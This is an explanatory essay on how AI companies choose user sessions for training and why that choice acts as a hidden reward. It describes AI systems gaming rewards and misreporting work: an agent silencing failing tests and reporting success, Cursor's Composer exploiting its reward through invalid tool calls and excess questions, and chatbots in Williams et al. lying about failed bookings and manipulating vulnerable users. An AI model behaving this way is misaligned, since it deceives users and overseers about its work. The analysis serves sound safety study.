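# Who decides which user sessions an AI company trains on

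## How records of product use become training data

AI companies train their models partly on records of people using them. A chatbot or a coding agent (a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code for its user) produces a log of what the user asked, what the model did and how the user reacted. The company can turn some of those logs into usage-derived training data, meaning examples used to train the next version of the model. The usual unit of this data is the session, one continuous stretch of work or conversation between a user and the model.

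A model that imitates bad sessions gets worse, so someone has to write a selection criterion, a rule that determines which sessions enter the training set and what label and weight each one gets. Whoever writes this rule also decides what the company counts as a session that went well, though the work can look like routine data cleaning.

### Which developers train on sessions

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six US developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The finding is tentative because a privacy policy shows what a company permits itself to do, but not how much of it the company does.

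The companies describe their default training settings on their own pages. People on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans share their data for training unless they switch the setting off, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, while sharing is off by default for business plans and the API, through which other firms build on the models. Anthropic trains on consumer chats and coding sessions if the user allows it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, though Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that in August 2025 the company moved from asking users to opt in to letting them opt out. Google's Keep Activity setting governs training on Gemini chats, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), and under its earlier name the setting was on by default for adults (Google, 2025). Microsoft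 lets users of its consumer Copilot opt out. Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training sources and mentions no opt-out there.

On 24 April 2026, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, also began training on sessions from the individual plans of its coding assistant unless the user opts out. It had already tried this with Microsoft employees, and it cited users accepting more of the model's suggestions as evidence of improvement.

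These pages cover permission but contain almost nothing about what happens to the permitted sessions. Meta mentions removing "low-quality content" but does not define the term.

### One session, from log to release

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to change how a web shop calculates shipping costs. The agent edits the code and runs the project's tests, which check whether the code still does what it should. One test fails. The agent adds a line that makes the test runner skip that test, runs the rest and reports that everything passes. The programmer reads the report, accepts the changes and moves on.

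The first step is to record what users do. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published one of the fuller accounts of the whole process, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). It starts with client-side instrumentation, which is code inside the user's editor that turns clicks and edits into data. GitHub's list of what it may collect shows how detailed these records can be. The list includes the code around the cursor, file names, how the user moves through the project, and which outputs the user accepted or modified. A log this detailed would contain the whole shipping session, including the line that skips the test.

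Next the company removes data it may not use or does not want. It normally drops the session if the programmer has opted out or works under a business contract that excludes training. It also normally drops the temporary or incognito chats that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer. Anthropic separates the remaining sessions from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes similar filtering for personal information, along with the removal of duplicates.

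Ratings are an exception to the opt-out. If a user who has opted out of training presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google likewise collects up to the last 24 hours of chats when a user submits feedback with Keep Activity off. Before anyone judges the quality of the conversations, the mix of people in the data has already shifted away from business customers and probably somewhat towards people who press rating buttons.

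The company then scores each remaining session with a number or a label. It cannot ask millions of users how their sessions went, so it usually bases the score on something they did anyway. If accepting the changes counts as success, the shipping session scores 1. Selection sets the threshold for keeping a session, for instance "keep every session that scored 1". Weighting determines how much each kept session counts. A company might repeat examples of a rare task, or cap the number that come from one heavy user. Together these three steps make up the selection criterion.

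Human reviewers can also step in at this point. Google has them assess a subset of chats and suggest better responses, which it uses to improve its models. If a reviewer had noticed the skipped test in the shipping session, the session could have been used to train the model not to skip the test.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. Judgments about sessions matter mostly in post-training, where developers use two main methods.

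Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses. The developer gives the model a conversation up to some point, along with the response that should follow, and adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make that response more probable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after an update made ChatGPT too flattering, describes this stage as using "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". A response from a logged session can also serve as an example. The basic method uses only examples to copy and none to avoid, so including the shipping session makes the model slightly more likely to skip a failing test.

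In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely and low-reward ones less likely. The reward can come directly from users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a reward that is positive when a programmer accepts a suggested edit and negative when the programmer rejects it. The reward can also come from a reward model, a second model trained on past judgments to predict what people will approve of. OpenAI combines rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and notes that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning can push a model away from bad responses. It can also make a rewarded habit much more common than it was in the original logs.

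The company tests the new version before release. As of May 2025, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, safety evaluations, and hand testing by experienced staff, followed by a small A/B test. In an A/B test, a random group of users gets the new model and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The same sorts of reaction can go into the training data, so the A/B test is a weak check on them. Users who did not notice a skipped test in the logged sessions are unlikely to notice one when trying the new model.

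After releasing a new version, the company uses people's sessions with it in the next round of training. The pace varies by company. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, whereas Cursor can release a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours.

### What the user signals record

A user signal is any user action that the company treats as an evaluation of the model. The last row of the table lists a substitute for user signals, in which a second model does the evaluation.

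| Signal | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A deliberate opinion of one response | Everyone who presses nothing, and any fault the user did not notice |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two responses the user prefers | Whether either was any good, and how it worked out later |
| Edit kept | Whether the model's change is still in the user's work some time later | Why it stayed: the user may never have checked it |
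| Follow-up message | Whether the user's next message is annoyed or asks for a correction | People who give up without a word, and people who believe a false report |
| Return visit | Whether, and how often, the person comes back | The reason, which may be habit or an employer's choice of software, and which session deserves the credit |
| A second model's judgement that the task succeeded | How the session compares with a written standard, as that model applies it | Anything outside the log, and mistakes that both models tend to make |

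Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the best publicly documented of these signals. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and GitHub all tell users that ratings may be used for training or model improvement, and OpenAI has confirmed using them as a reward. Jackson and colleagues report two measures of user reaction for Cursor's coding model, kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups.

A 2024 xAI privacy policy, since superseded, listed the number and length of sessions and how often people use its chatbot Grok among the data xAI used to provide the service and train its models. This doesn't show that xAI rewarded the model for bringing people back. For the second model, the closest published method is Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles. One principle that Anthropic quotes is to choose the response "most respectful of everyone's privacy". Comparing responses with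 a principle is different from working out whether a programmer's task got done.

The shipping session would do well on most rows of the table. The edit stays in the code, the programmer doesn't complain, and any rating they give is probably a thumbs-up. A second model with access to the full log could catch the skipped test, but only if someone had told it to look for such problems.

### The teams involved

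Companies rarely publish who does which part of this work, and team names differ, so the following describes the usual division of labour rather than that of any particular company.

Product teams decide what the product does. They design the accept button and the rating buttons, and so determine which signals exist. Growth teams are responsible for how many people sign up, return and pay, and they routinely run A/B tests. Post-training teams assemble the datasets, build the rewards and run the training. Model-behaviour teams write down how the model should respond and test new versions by hand. At OpenAI, the "experienced model designers" who test by hand work from the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Alignment staff study whether a model's behaviour and aims match what its developers intend, including cases where the model appears to have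 done the task but has not. Privacy teams decide which data the company may use and how it must remove personal details.

The shipping session would still enter the training set even if most of these people did their jobs properly. The user had not opted out, the accept button worked as designed, and the post-training team's code correctly identified the session as accepted. Acceptance does not establish that a session is good, and a privacy team would check for that only if somebody had widened its job well beyond permission.

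### A running example

Some figures make the problem easier to follow. All of them are invented, and they describe no real product.

A coding agent encounters a failing test in 100 sessions. In 30 of them it silences the test and reports success, as in the shipping session. In the other 70 it reports the failure and asks the user what to do. Users accept 80% of the sessions with a silenced test and 60% of the honest ones. The gap may arise because a report of success lets users move on, while a question takes time to answer, and some users close the window and fix the problem themselves.

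The selection criterion keeps every accepted session and counts each one equally. The acceptance rate, the share of sessions of a given kind that the criterion lets through, is therefore 80% for silenced tests and 60% for honest reports. The training set receives 24 sessions with silenced tests and 42 with honest reports. Honest reports are still the majority, but silenced tests make up a larger share than they did in the log. The criterion contains no instruction about tests, and whoever wrote it may never have thought about them. The example leaves out opt-outs, unequal weights and other sources of training data, which a real company would also have to consider.

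## Why choosing the good sessions amounts to choosing a reward

A model that learns to imitate the 66 accepted sessions in the running example will silence tests somewhat more often than the model that produced the log. The keep-or-drop rule works as a reward function even though nobody wrote one, and this can be proved in a few lines.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea through robotics research to at least 1997 and consider it underexplored for large models. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) stated the converse in their title, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*.

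### A reward of 1 or 0

Let $x$ be the task, meaning everything the model is given at the start, including the user's request and the project's files. Let $y$ be what the model does. The model that produced the log does $y$ on task $x$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$, and the model in training does it with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the criterion keeps session $i$ and 0 otherwise.

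Supervised fine-tuning adjusts $\pi$ to make the kept sessions as probable as possible. In practice it maximises the sum of their log-probabilities, because sums are easier to handle than long products. A dropped session multiplied by zero adds nothing, so the same sum can run over the whole log:

$$\sum_{\text{kept}} \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i) \;=\; \sum_{\text{all}} r_i \, \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

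The right-hand side is a reward-weighted log-likelihood, with a reward of 1 for every kept session and 0 for every dropped one.

Fine-tuning on the kept sessions is nearly the same as REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE samples a response from the model, computes the change to the weights that would make that response more probable, and multiplies the change by the reward. If the logged sessions come from the model in training, the first step of fine-tuning on the kept ones is, on average, a step of REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for kept sessions and 0 for the rest. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary fine-tuning as the special case in which every positive reward equals 1 and the source of the data stays fixed.

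After the first step the two methods part ways. REINFORCE draws new responses from the changed model, while fine-tuning carries on with the old log. Qin and Springenberg work out how much of the connection survives. They start from the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises, the average reward $J(\pi)$, which here is the acceptance rate the new model would achieve. To estimate it from old sessions, one has to multiply each session's reward by $u = \pi(y \mid x)/p(y \mid x)$, the factor by which the new model is more likely than the old one to respond that way. For any positive number, $u \geq 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Substituting this gives

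$$J(\pi) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\, r \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big] + \text{constant}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average over logged sessions and the constant does not depend on the new model. Fine-tuning on kept sessions raises the right-hand side, so it raises a floor under the new model's acceptance rate. The floor touches the true value when the two models are identical and sinks further below it as they diverge. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same inequality to derive bounds for rewards of 1 or 0.

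Some criteria give each session a weight instead of a yes or no, and that weight replaces $r_i$. Qin and Springenberg also cover this case, and recommend sampling sessions in proportion to their quality scores when those scores exist.

### Where one round of training leads

The bound shows the direction of training but not the destination. To find that, suppose the company has plenty of data and trains until the model fits it perfectly. Let $f(x,y)$ be the acceptance rate for behaviour $y$ on task $x$. Among the kept sessions for task $x$, each behaviour appears in proportion to how often it occurred times how often it got through. A perfectly fitted model reproduces those proportions:

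$$\pi_1(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, f(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

The denominator $Z(x)$ is the average acceptance rate on the task. Dividing by it normalises the probabilities, meaning that they add up to 1.

In the running example, the average acceptance rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66. The new model silences the test with probability 0.24/0.66, or about 36%, up from 30%.

Qin and Springenberg give an even smaller example. An agent pulls one of two levers at random. The left lever succeeds half the time and the right one always does. Fine-tuning on the successes produces an agent that pulls the right lever two thirds of the time. Its average success rises from 75% to 83%, but the best policy would always pull the right lever. The agent falls short because the kept data contain no failures, so they don't directly show how often each lever failed.

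The result depends only on the ratio between the acceptance rates. If the company kept 8% of silenced tests and 6% of honest reports, the model would still end up silencing tests in 36% of sessions. That filter would be a weak reward even though it discards more than nine sessions in ten. A more lenient filter can be a stronger reward. If the company kept 80% of silenced tests and 10% of honest reports, a single round would take the model from 30% to about 77%.

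### Repeating the round

Suppose the company now releases the new model, logs fresh sessions, applies the same criterion and trains again. Each round multiplies the probabilities by the acceptance rate once more, so after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\, f(x,y)^k$$

where $\propto$ means "equal after normalising". In the running example every round multiplies the odds of silencing the test by 0.8/0.6, or four thirds.

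| Rounds | Silenced tests | Honest reports | Sessions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% | 66% |
| 1 | 36% | 64% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 5 | 64% | 36% | 73% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 78% |

A company that tracked only the last column would see ten improvements in a row.

The formula also has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. Developers rarely let a model chase a reward without restraint, because it may drift into strange behaviour. They often subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The model then maximises

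$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $p$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. The known solution is $\pi(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reward is $\log f$ and the penalty is $1/k$, the exponential becomes $f^k$. Repeated selection and imitation thus lands on exactly the model that KL-regularised reinforcement learning would produce, and each extra round makes drift cheaper.

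The reward $\log f$ ranks behaviours in the same order as the earlier reward of 1 or 0, because the 1s and 0s average to $f$ over many sessions with the same behaviour, and taking a logarithm preserves the ranking. The logarithm does change the scale, so going from 5% to 10% acceptance adds as much reward as going from 40% to 80%.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a closely related result for a different kind of selection. They model image generators that show users several candidates and add the favourite to the next training set. When the number of candidates is very large, $t$ rounds of retraining are equivalent to KL-regularised reinforcement learning with penalty $1/t$. The exponential of the users' underlying reward corresponds to $f$ here. With fewer candidates, the selection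 is weaker. If users choose among four images, as on Midjourney, no image can become more than four times as likely in one round.

They also show that the gain per round grows with the variance of the reward, meaning how much the model's outputs differ in how well people like them. For acceptance rates, one round raises the average by exactly the variance of $f$ divided by its mean. In the running example that is 0.0084/0.66, or about 1.3 percentage points. The process slows once nearly all sessions look alike, and in the limit only the most accepted of the model's original behaviours remains.

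Experiments have found effects in the same direction as these results. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a generator repeatedly retrained on curated images produced more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred of the ten classes in its dataset.

The experiment closest to a deployed product is in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024). People played a game in which they described abstract shapes and a model had to select the right ones. A copy of the base model read each player's follow-up messages and labelled the previous move as positive or negative. The researchers then fine-tuned the playing model on the positive moves alone. Over six rounds of about 330 games each, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. When the researchers brought back the starting model at the end, it won only 33% of games, so the players'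 growing skill cannot explain the rise.

The exponent $k$ does not describe this experiment exactly, because the researchers retrained the model from scratch each round on all the data collected so far. Players could see which shapes the model had selected, so their reactions tracked success fairly well. The experiment is good evidence that selection can move a model a long way in a few rounds, but the direction depends on the selection criterion.

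### The mix of tasks also changes

The calculations so far hold the task fixed. A criterion also shifts the training set toward tasks whose sessions it accepts more often. If $d(x)$ is a task's share of the log and $Z(x)$ is its acceptance rate, the task's share of the training set is proportional to $d(x)\,Z(x)$.

Suppose hard and easy tasks are equally common, and users accept 20% of the hard sessions and 80% of the easy ones. Out of 100 sessions, 10 hard ones and 40 easy ones enter the training set. Hard tasks were half of what users asked for but are only 20% of the training set.

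With unlimited data and a perfect fit, this would do no harm, because the model would learn the right response to each task separately. But real models have limited training time, and habits learned on one task affect how they handle others. Le Roux and colleagues point out that challenging problems may yield few positive examples. Some of the few hard sessions that are accepted may also be false successes, since a model can get a session accepted by reporting a success that did not happen.

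Unlike the preference for silenced tests, this tilt does not automatically compound, because users bring new tasks each round, but it would if they stopped bringing hard ones. A company can also correct the tilt by weighting sessions. In this example, counting each hard session four times as heavily as an easy one restores an even split. The weighting doesn't change the preferences within each task, so the model would still learn to silence tests.

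### Dropping a session when failures carry a penalty

When a company trains only on the sessions it keeps, dropping a session amounts to giving it the lowest possible score. If the company also penalises failures, a dropped session no longer scores lowest. For example, if a success earns +1 and a failure earns −1, a session that the pipeline drops, perhaps because the log is damaged or a tool crashed, contributes 0, which is worse than a success but better than a failure.

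Let $s$ be the model's chance of success on a task. If the session counts, the expected reward is $s - (1 - s) = 2s - 1$, which is negative whenever $s$ is below 50%. At a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.4, while anything that gets the session dropped earns 0, so training will favour getting the session dropped. This happened at Cursor with broken tool calls, as the next section describes.

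Training can spread a behaviour even when the pipeline drops every session that contains it. The penalties for failed attempts make honest attempts less probable. Because probabilities must add up to 1, whatever the model might do instead becomes more probable, including the behaviour that gets sessions dropped.

The 50% threshold depends on the scores. If success scores $a$ and failure scores $-b$, being dropped gives a higher expected score when the chance of success, $s$, is below $b/(a+b)$. In the reinforcement learning variants of their experiment, Chen and colleagues gave +1 for positive feedback, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for negative, and they remark that the zero in effect removes the neutral turns. On those scores alone, being dropped would give a higher expected score only when the chance of success fell below about 9%.

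Many reinforcement learning algorithms subtract a baseline, often the average reward, from each score before training, which can move the threshold the other way. If the model succeeds on 70% of counted sessions, the average is +0.4, and an attempt's expected score now has to exceed that. A dropped session still contributes 0 because it is left out of the calculation, so training favors dropping sessions on every task where the model's chance of success is below 70%. Computing the baseline separately for each task removes the incentive on average, because the adjusted scores of the counted attempts at a task then sum to zero. A simpler remedy is to score a dropped session as a failure when the model caused the drop.

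The company could avoid the problem by dropping penalties, and it has engineering reasons to do so. Le Roux and colleagues show that penalising old failures can wreck a model, because the training objective then includes a term that grows without limit as the probability of a logged failure approaches zero. Training can keep lowering the probability of a single bad session until the model produces garbage. Chen and colleagues also got their best results from positive examples alone. An engineer may sensibly discard failures to keep training stable, but the choice of which sessions to discard still sets the reward.

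### How strong the pressure is in practice

Someone could accept this algebra and still doubt that it matters much, since one round moved the running example by only six percentage points. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training AI agents, notes that in filtered fine-tuning only the small number of rounds penalises drift, and that such methods tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning. This fits the formula, in which few rounds mean a large penalty.

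The objection is correct for a single round with similar acceptance rates. It is weaker when the rates differ a lot, as in the jump from 30% to 77%, or when the company repeats the process. Five rounds with the same criterion take silenced tests to 64%, and OpenAI made about five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. The comparison is only a rough guide to pace, because OpenAI has not said that each update repeated the same selection, and no company is likely to train on accepted sessions alone.

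Adding other data makes a large difference. Suppose that in every round a fixed share of the training set consists of unfiltered sessions from the starting model, 30% of which contain silenced tests. However many rounds follow, the model then settles at these levels:

| Share of unfiltered original data | Silenced tests in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 25% | 51% |
| 50% | 37% |

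Ferbach and colleagues prove in general that mixing in reference data limits the drift, though the average reward still ends up above its starting point. The experiments in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* suggest that a limited amount of real data does not protect against malicious curation. A company relying on such data would need to know how much it was using, since that amount is as much a part of the reward design as the filter is.

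A modest change in the training code can also give the same selection criterion a much stronger effect. Qin and Springenberg propose giving extra weight to kept sessions that the model in training now finds more probable, and updating those weights as it learns. In the lever example, the agent then learns to pull the right lever every time, whereas the same filtered data took it only two thirds of the way without the weights. They also tried the method on a language model with 1,000 worked maths problems. It scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a competition exam, against 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The exam has only 30 questions, so the gain is three questions, and on a larger set of 500 problems the two methods were almost level.

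All the multi-round figures are also based on fixed acceptance rates. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets users' preferences change along with the model. In the formula, $f^k$ then becomes a product of $k$ different acceptance rates. If programmers learned to look for skipped tests, the acceptance rate for silenced tests could fall below that for honest reports, which would reverse the trend. If they came to trust the agent and stopped checking, the trend would speed up.

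### Sessions from an older or different model

The derivation assumed that the logged sessions came from the model being trained. Companies often train a new model on sessions from an older one, and sometimes on examples from a different model or from people. The connection to reinforcement learning is looser in those cases.

The formula for one round still works, but $p$ now describes whatever produced the log. Suppose an older model silenced the failing test half the time, with the same acceptance rates as before. The test is then silenced in 0.40/0.70, or 57%, of the kept sessions. A new model that started at 30% and fitted these sessions perfectly would also reach 57%. Training on the unfiltered log would have taken it to 50%, so the older model's behavior accounts for 20 points of the 27-point increase and the filter for seven.

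Several papers argue that imitation implies a reward. *GFT* (2026) rewrites fine-tuning on an expert's examples as reinforcement learning in which a response earns 1 only if it matches the example exactly. Each match is also weighted by one over the probability the model gives it, so the least probable examples count the most. In *Beyond Imitation* (2025), Li, Vu and colleagues prove that fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. They recovered a reward for every token (a word or fragment of one) from fine-tuned models and used it to improve those models further on instruction-following tests. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* also treats fine-tuning as a special case of learning an implicit reward.

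These results support a weaker claim than the one for a model's own sessions. With borrowed data, the implied reward reflects both the source's habits and the company's choices, so whoever writes the criterion controls only part of that reward. Choosing the source is also a selection decision, though.

Selection from any log is also limited to changing the frequency of behaviour that is already there. If no session shows the agent fixing the underlying bug, $p$ is zero for that behaviour, and multiplying it by any acceptance rate leaves it at zero. The model may still generalise to something new, but the criterion cannot select for it.

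### Telling a reward from a choice of topics

Some filters do not seem to reward anything. A company might keep only sessions about the programming language Python because it wants a better Python assistant. If acceptance depends on the task alone, $f(x,y)$ is some function $g(x)$ that takes the same value for every behaviour. It then cancels:

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)\, g(x)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, g(x)} = p(y \mid x)$$

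A filter acts as a reward to the extent that, for a given task, acceptance depends on what the model did. That extent can be measured by how much acceptance rates vary between different responses to the same task. If they don't vary, the filter only changes which tasks the model practises, and doesn't train it to handle any of them differently.

Many filters that look like housekeeping fail to be neutral on this test.

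| Filter | Does acceptance depend on what the model did? |
|---|---|
| Drop users who opted out beforehand | No, since the choice came before the session, though it changes whose tasks are in the data |
| Keep only Python sessions | No if the user chose the language, yes if the model did |
| Drop sessions containing personal details | No if the user's request contained them, yes if the model asked for them |
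| Drop very long sessions | Usually yes, since the model's approach affects the length, and so does giving up early |
| Drop sessions where the user gets annoyed | Yes, since the annoyance is often a response to the model |

The last row shows why "the task" has to mean what the model was given at the start. A rule about the user's later messages is also indirectly a rule about the model's behavior, because those messages depend on what the model did before them.

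The phrase "given the task" also matters when someone checks a filter against real logs. Sessions in which the agent silences tests could have a higher acceptance rate simply because it does this mostly on small, easy jobs that users accept anyway. A fair comparison looks at different behaviour on the same task. If the filter reads only the log, a company can have the model attempt each task many times and see which attempts pass the filter. A filter based on user reactions is harder to check, because real users have to react to each version, for instance in an A/B test.

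One line of research seems to contradict the claim because it treats filtering as an alternative to rewarding. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems by rewarding correct final answers. In a sample of responses from one model, a second model judged that 26.28% of the correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. A filter that checked only the answer would keep all of these flawed responses, much as the shipping session passed because the user accepted it.

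The researchers also used a separate model to score each step of the reasoning. They argue that adding its scores to the reward makes reward hacking more likely, so they instead used the scores to choose which responses to train on. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%, so the filter helped but left about a third of them in. Filtering still led to better results than adding the scores to the reward.

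By the test above, this filter is itself a reward, because whether a correct answer passes depends on how the model reached it. It may be safer than a direct reward because its effect is capped. A response that passes gains nothing more from a higher score, whereas a direct reward increases with every extra point the model can get from a fallible judge.

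## What models learn when success is measured by user reactions

Several developers and researchers have trained models on user reactions and reported the results. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, most closely matches the running example because it learns from the reactions of working programmers.

### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding sessions. Jackson and colleagues argue that the user is the hardest part to simulate, so they added reinforcement learning on real sessions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs automated tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

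Working this fast means that the model being trained is the same, or almost the same, as the one that produced the sessions, which avoids most of the complications of learning from an older model's log. Jackson and colleagues warn that using older sessions would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (the time users wait) fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the two smaller changes is noise. The training also probably rewarded something close to those two measures. In the running example, one round of selection increases accepted sessions by a similar relative amount, about 2%, purely by making the agent silence more tests. Nothing suggests that Cursor's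 gain arose that way, but the rise in kept edits would look the same if it had.

Cursor also describes two cases of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its reward without doing what its designers wanted. The first involved tool calls, the instructions Composer uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples, though it does not say how it discovered the problem.

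In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so asking a question avoided any penalty for bad code. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and Composer edited less and less. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

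To make that change, somebody had to decide roughly how often the agent should ask instead of editing. Users' reactions had not provided the answer, since the reward built from them had caused the drift. The decision also affects honesty. In the running example, the agent should stop and ask when a test fails, so a correction that discouraged questions too strongly could lead it to silence tests more often.

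### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas on the live product "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", and each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher score by definition means a better model.

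The argument works for failures that users notice and react to, provided the company counts the reaction. Neither of Cursor's cases quite fits. Users could presumably see that a broken tool call hadn't helped them, but Cursor's pipeline discarded those examples. Users could also see the clarifying questions, but the reward kept favouring them until Cursor's monitoring detected the fall in editing.

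Cursor has also found unwanted behavior in its models without help from users. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated sessions, where staff saw the model leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or stop using any tool except the terminal. They added extra rewards to correct this behavior. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the next model found ways to complete practice tasks without doing the intended work. When asked to rebuild a deleted feature, for instance, it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Cursor found these workarounds using AI agents that monitor the training runs.

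In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when users cannot see the fault. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a second language model. Their training method, KTO, needs only individual examples marked good or bad, not pairs to compare. After each round of training, the updated model produced the next batch of conversations.

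In one setting, the chatbot tried to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. At other times it carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The shipping session also has a hidden failure, a false report and a satisfied user.

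A real traveller would eventually discover the lie, but by then the thumbs-up could already be in the training set. Cursor gets most of its feedback within an hour of an edit, but a skipped test may cause no trouble for weeks. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result. However, those users will have seen less of how the agent produced it.

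### Users who reward the wrong thing

In Williams and colleagues' other three settings, users could see the response and rewarded it anyway. The model learned to encourage simulated users who wanted support for a harmful plan, such as violence or drug use. It also learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The researchers acknowledge that this last setting is unrealistic.

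Assuming that everyone rewards encouragement of a harmful plan is also unrealistic, so the researchers repeated that setting with a mixed population. Most users now rewarded good advice, but a minority whose background suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot still rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from context and to behave harmfully only with them. It did so even when their background did not mention gullibility.

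The formula from the previous section predicts this. Selection works separately on each task, and what users reveal about themselves is part of the task, so a response that 98% of users would reject can still earn the highest reward from the other 2%. Averages hide the problem, and someone who read 20 random conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no susceptible user. Public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often did not detect the change either. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

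The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even at 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. For the second remedy, another model, GPT-4o-mini, selected the training conversations by removing harmful ones. This often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from booking, which the filter had more trouble recognising. In the settings with harmful plans and political opinions, the filter caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the model could still learn it from borderline conversations that passed.

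No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The results therefore show what training on exploitable feedback can do, but not how common such feedback is. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, small by today's standards. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues that tested real people and found that training on human feedback could teach a model to mislead evaluators about whether its answers were correct.

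Later evidence from deployed chatbots gives more reason to think the susceptible minority exists. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis of chat logs from people who had suffered psychological harm, which found high rates of sycophantic messages. It also cites a study in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) describes conversations in which a chatbot kept affirming a user's delusion. Relatives who read the conversations saw the user treat ordinary supportive phrases as evidence that the delusion was true. A user in that state is unlikely to supply the bug report that Cursor's argument depends on.

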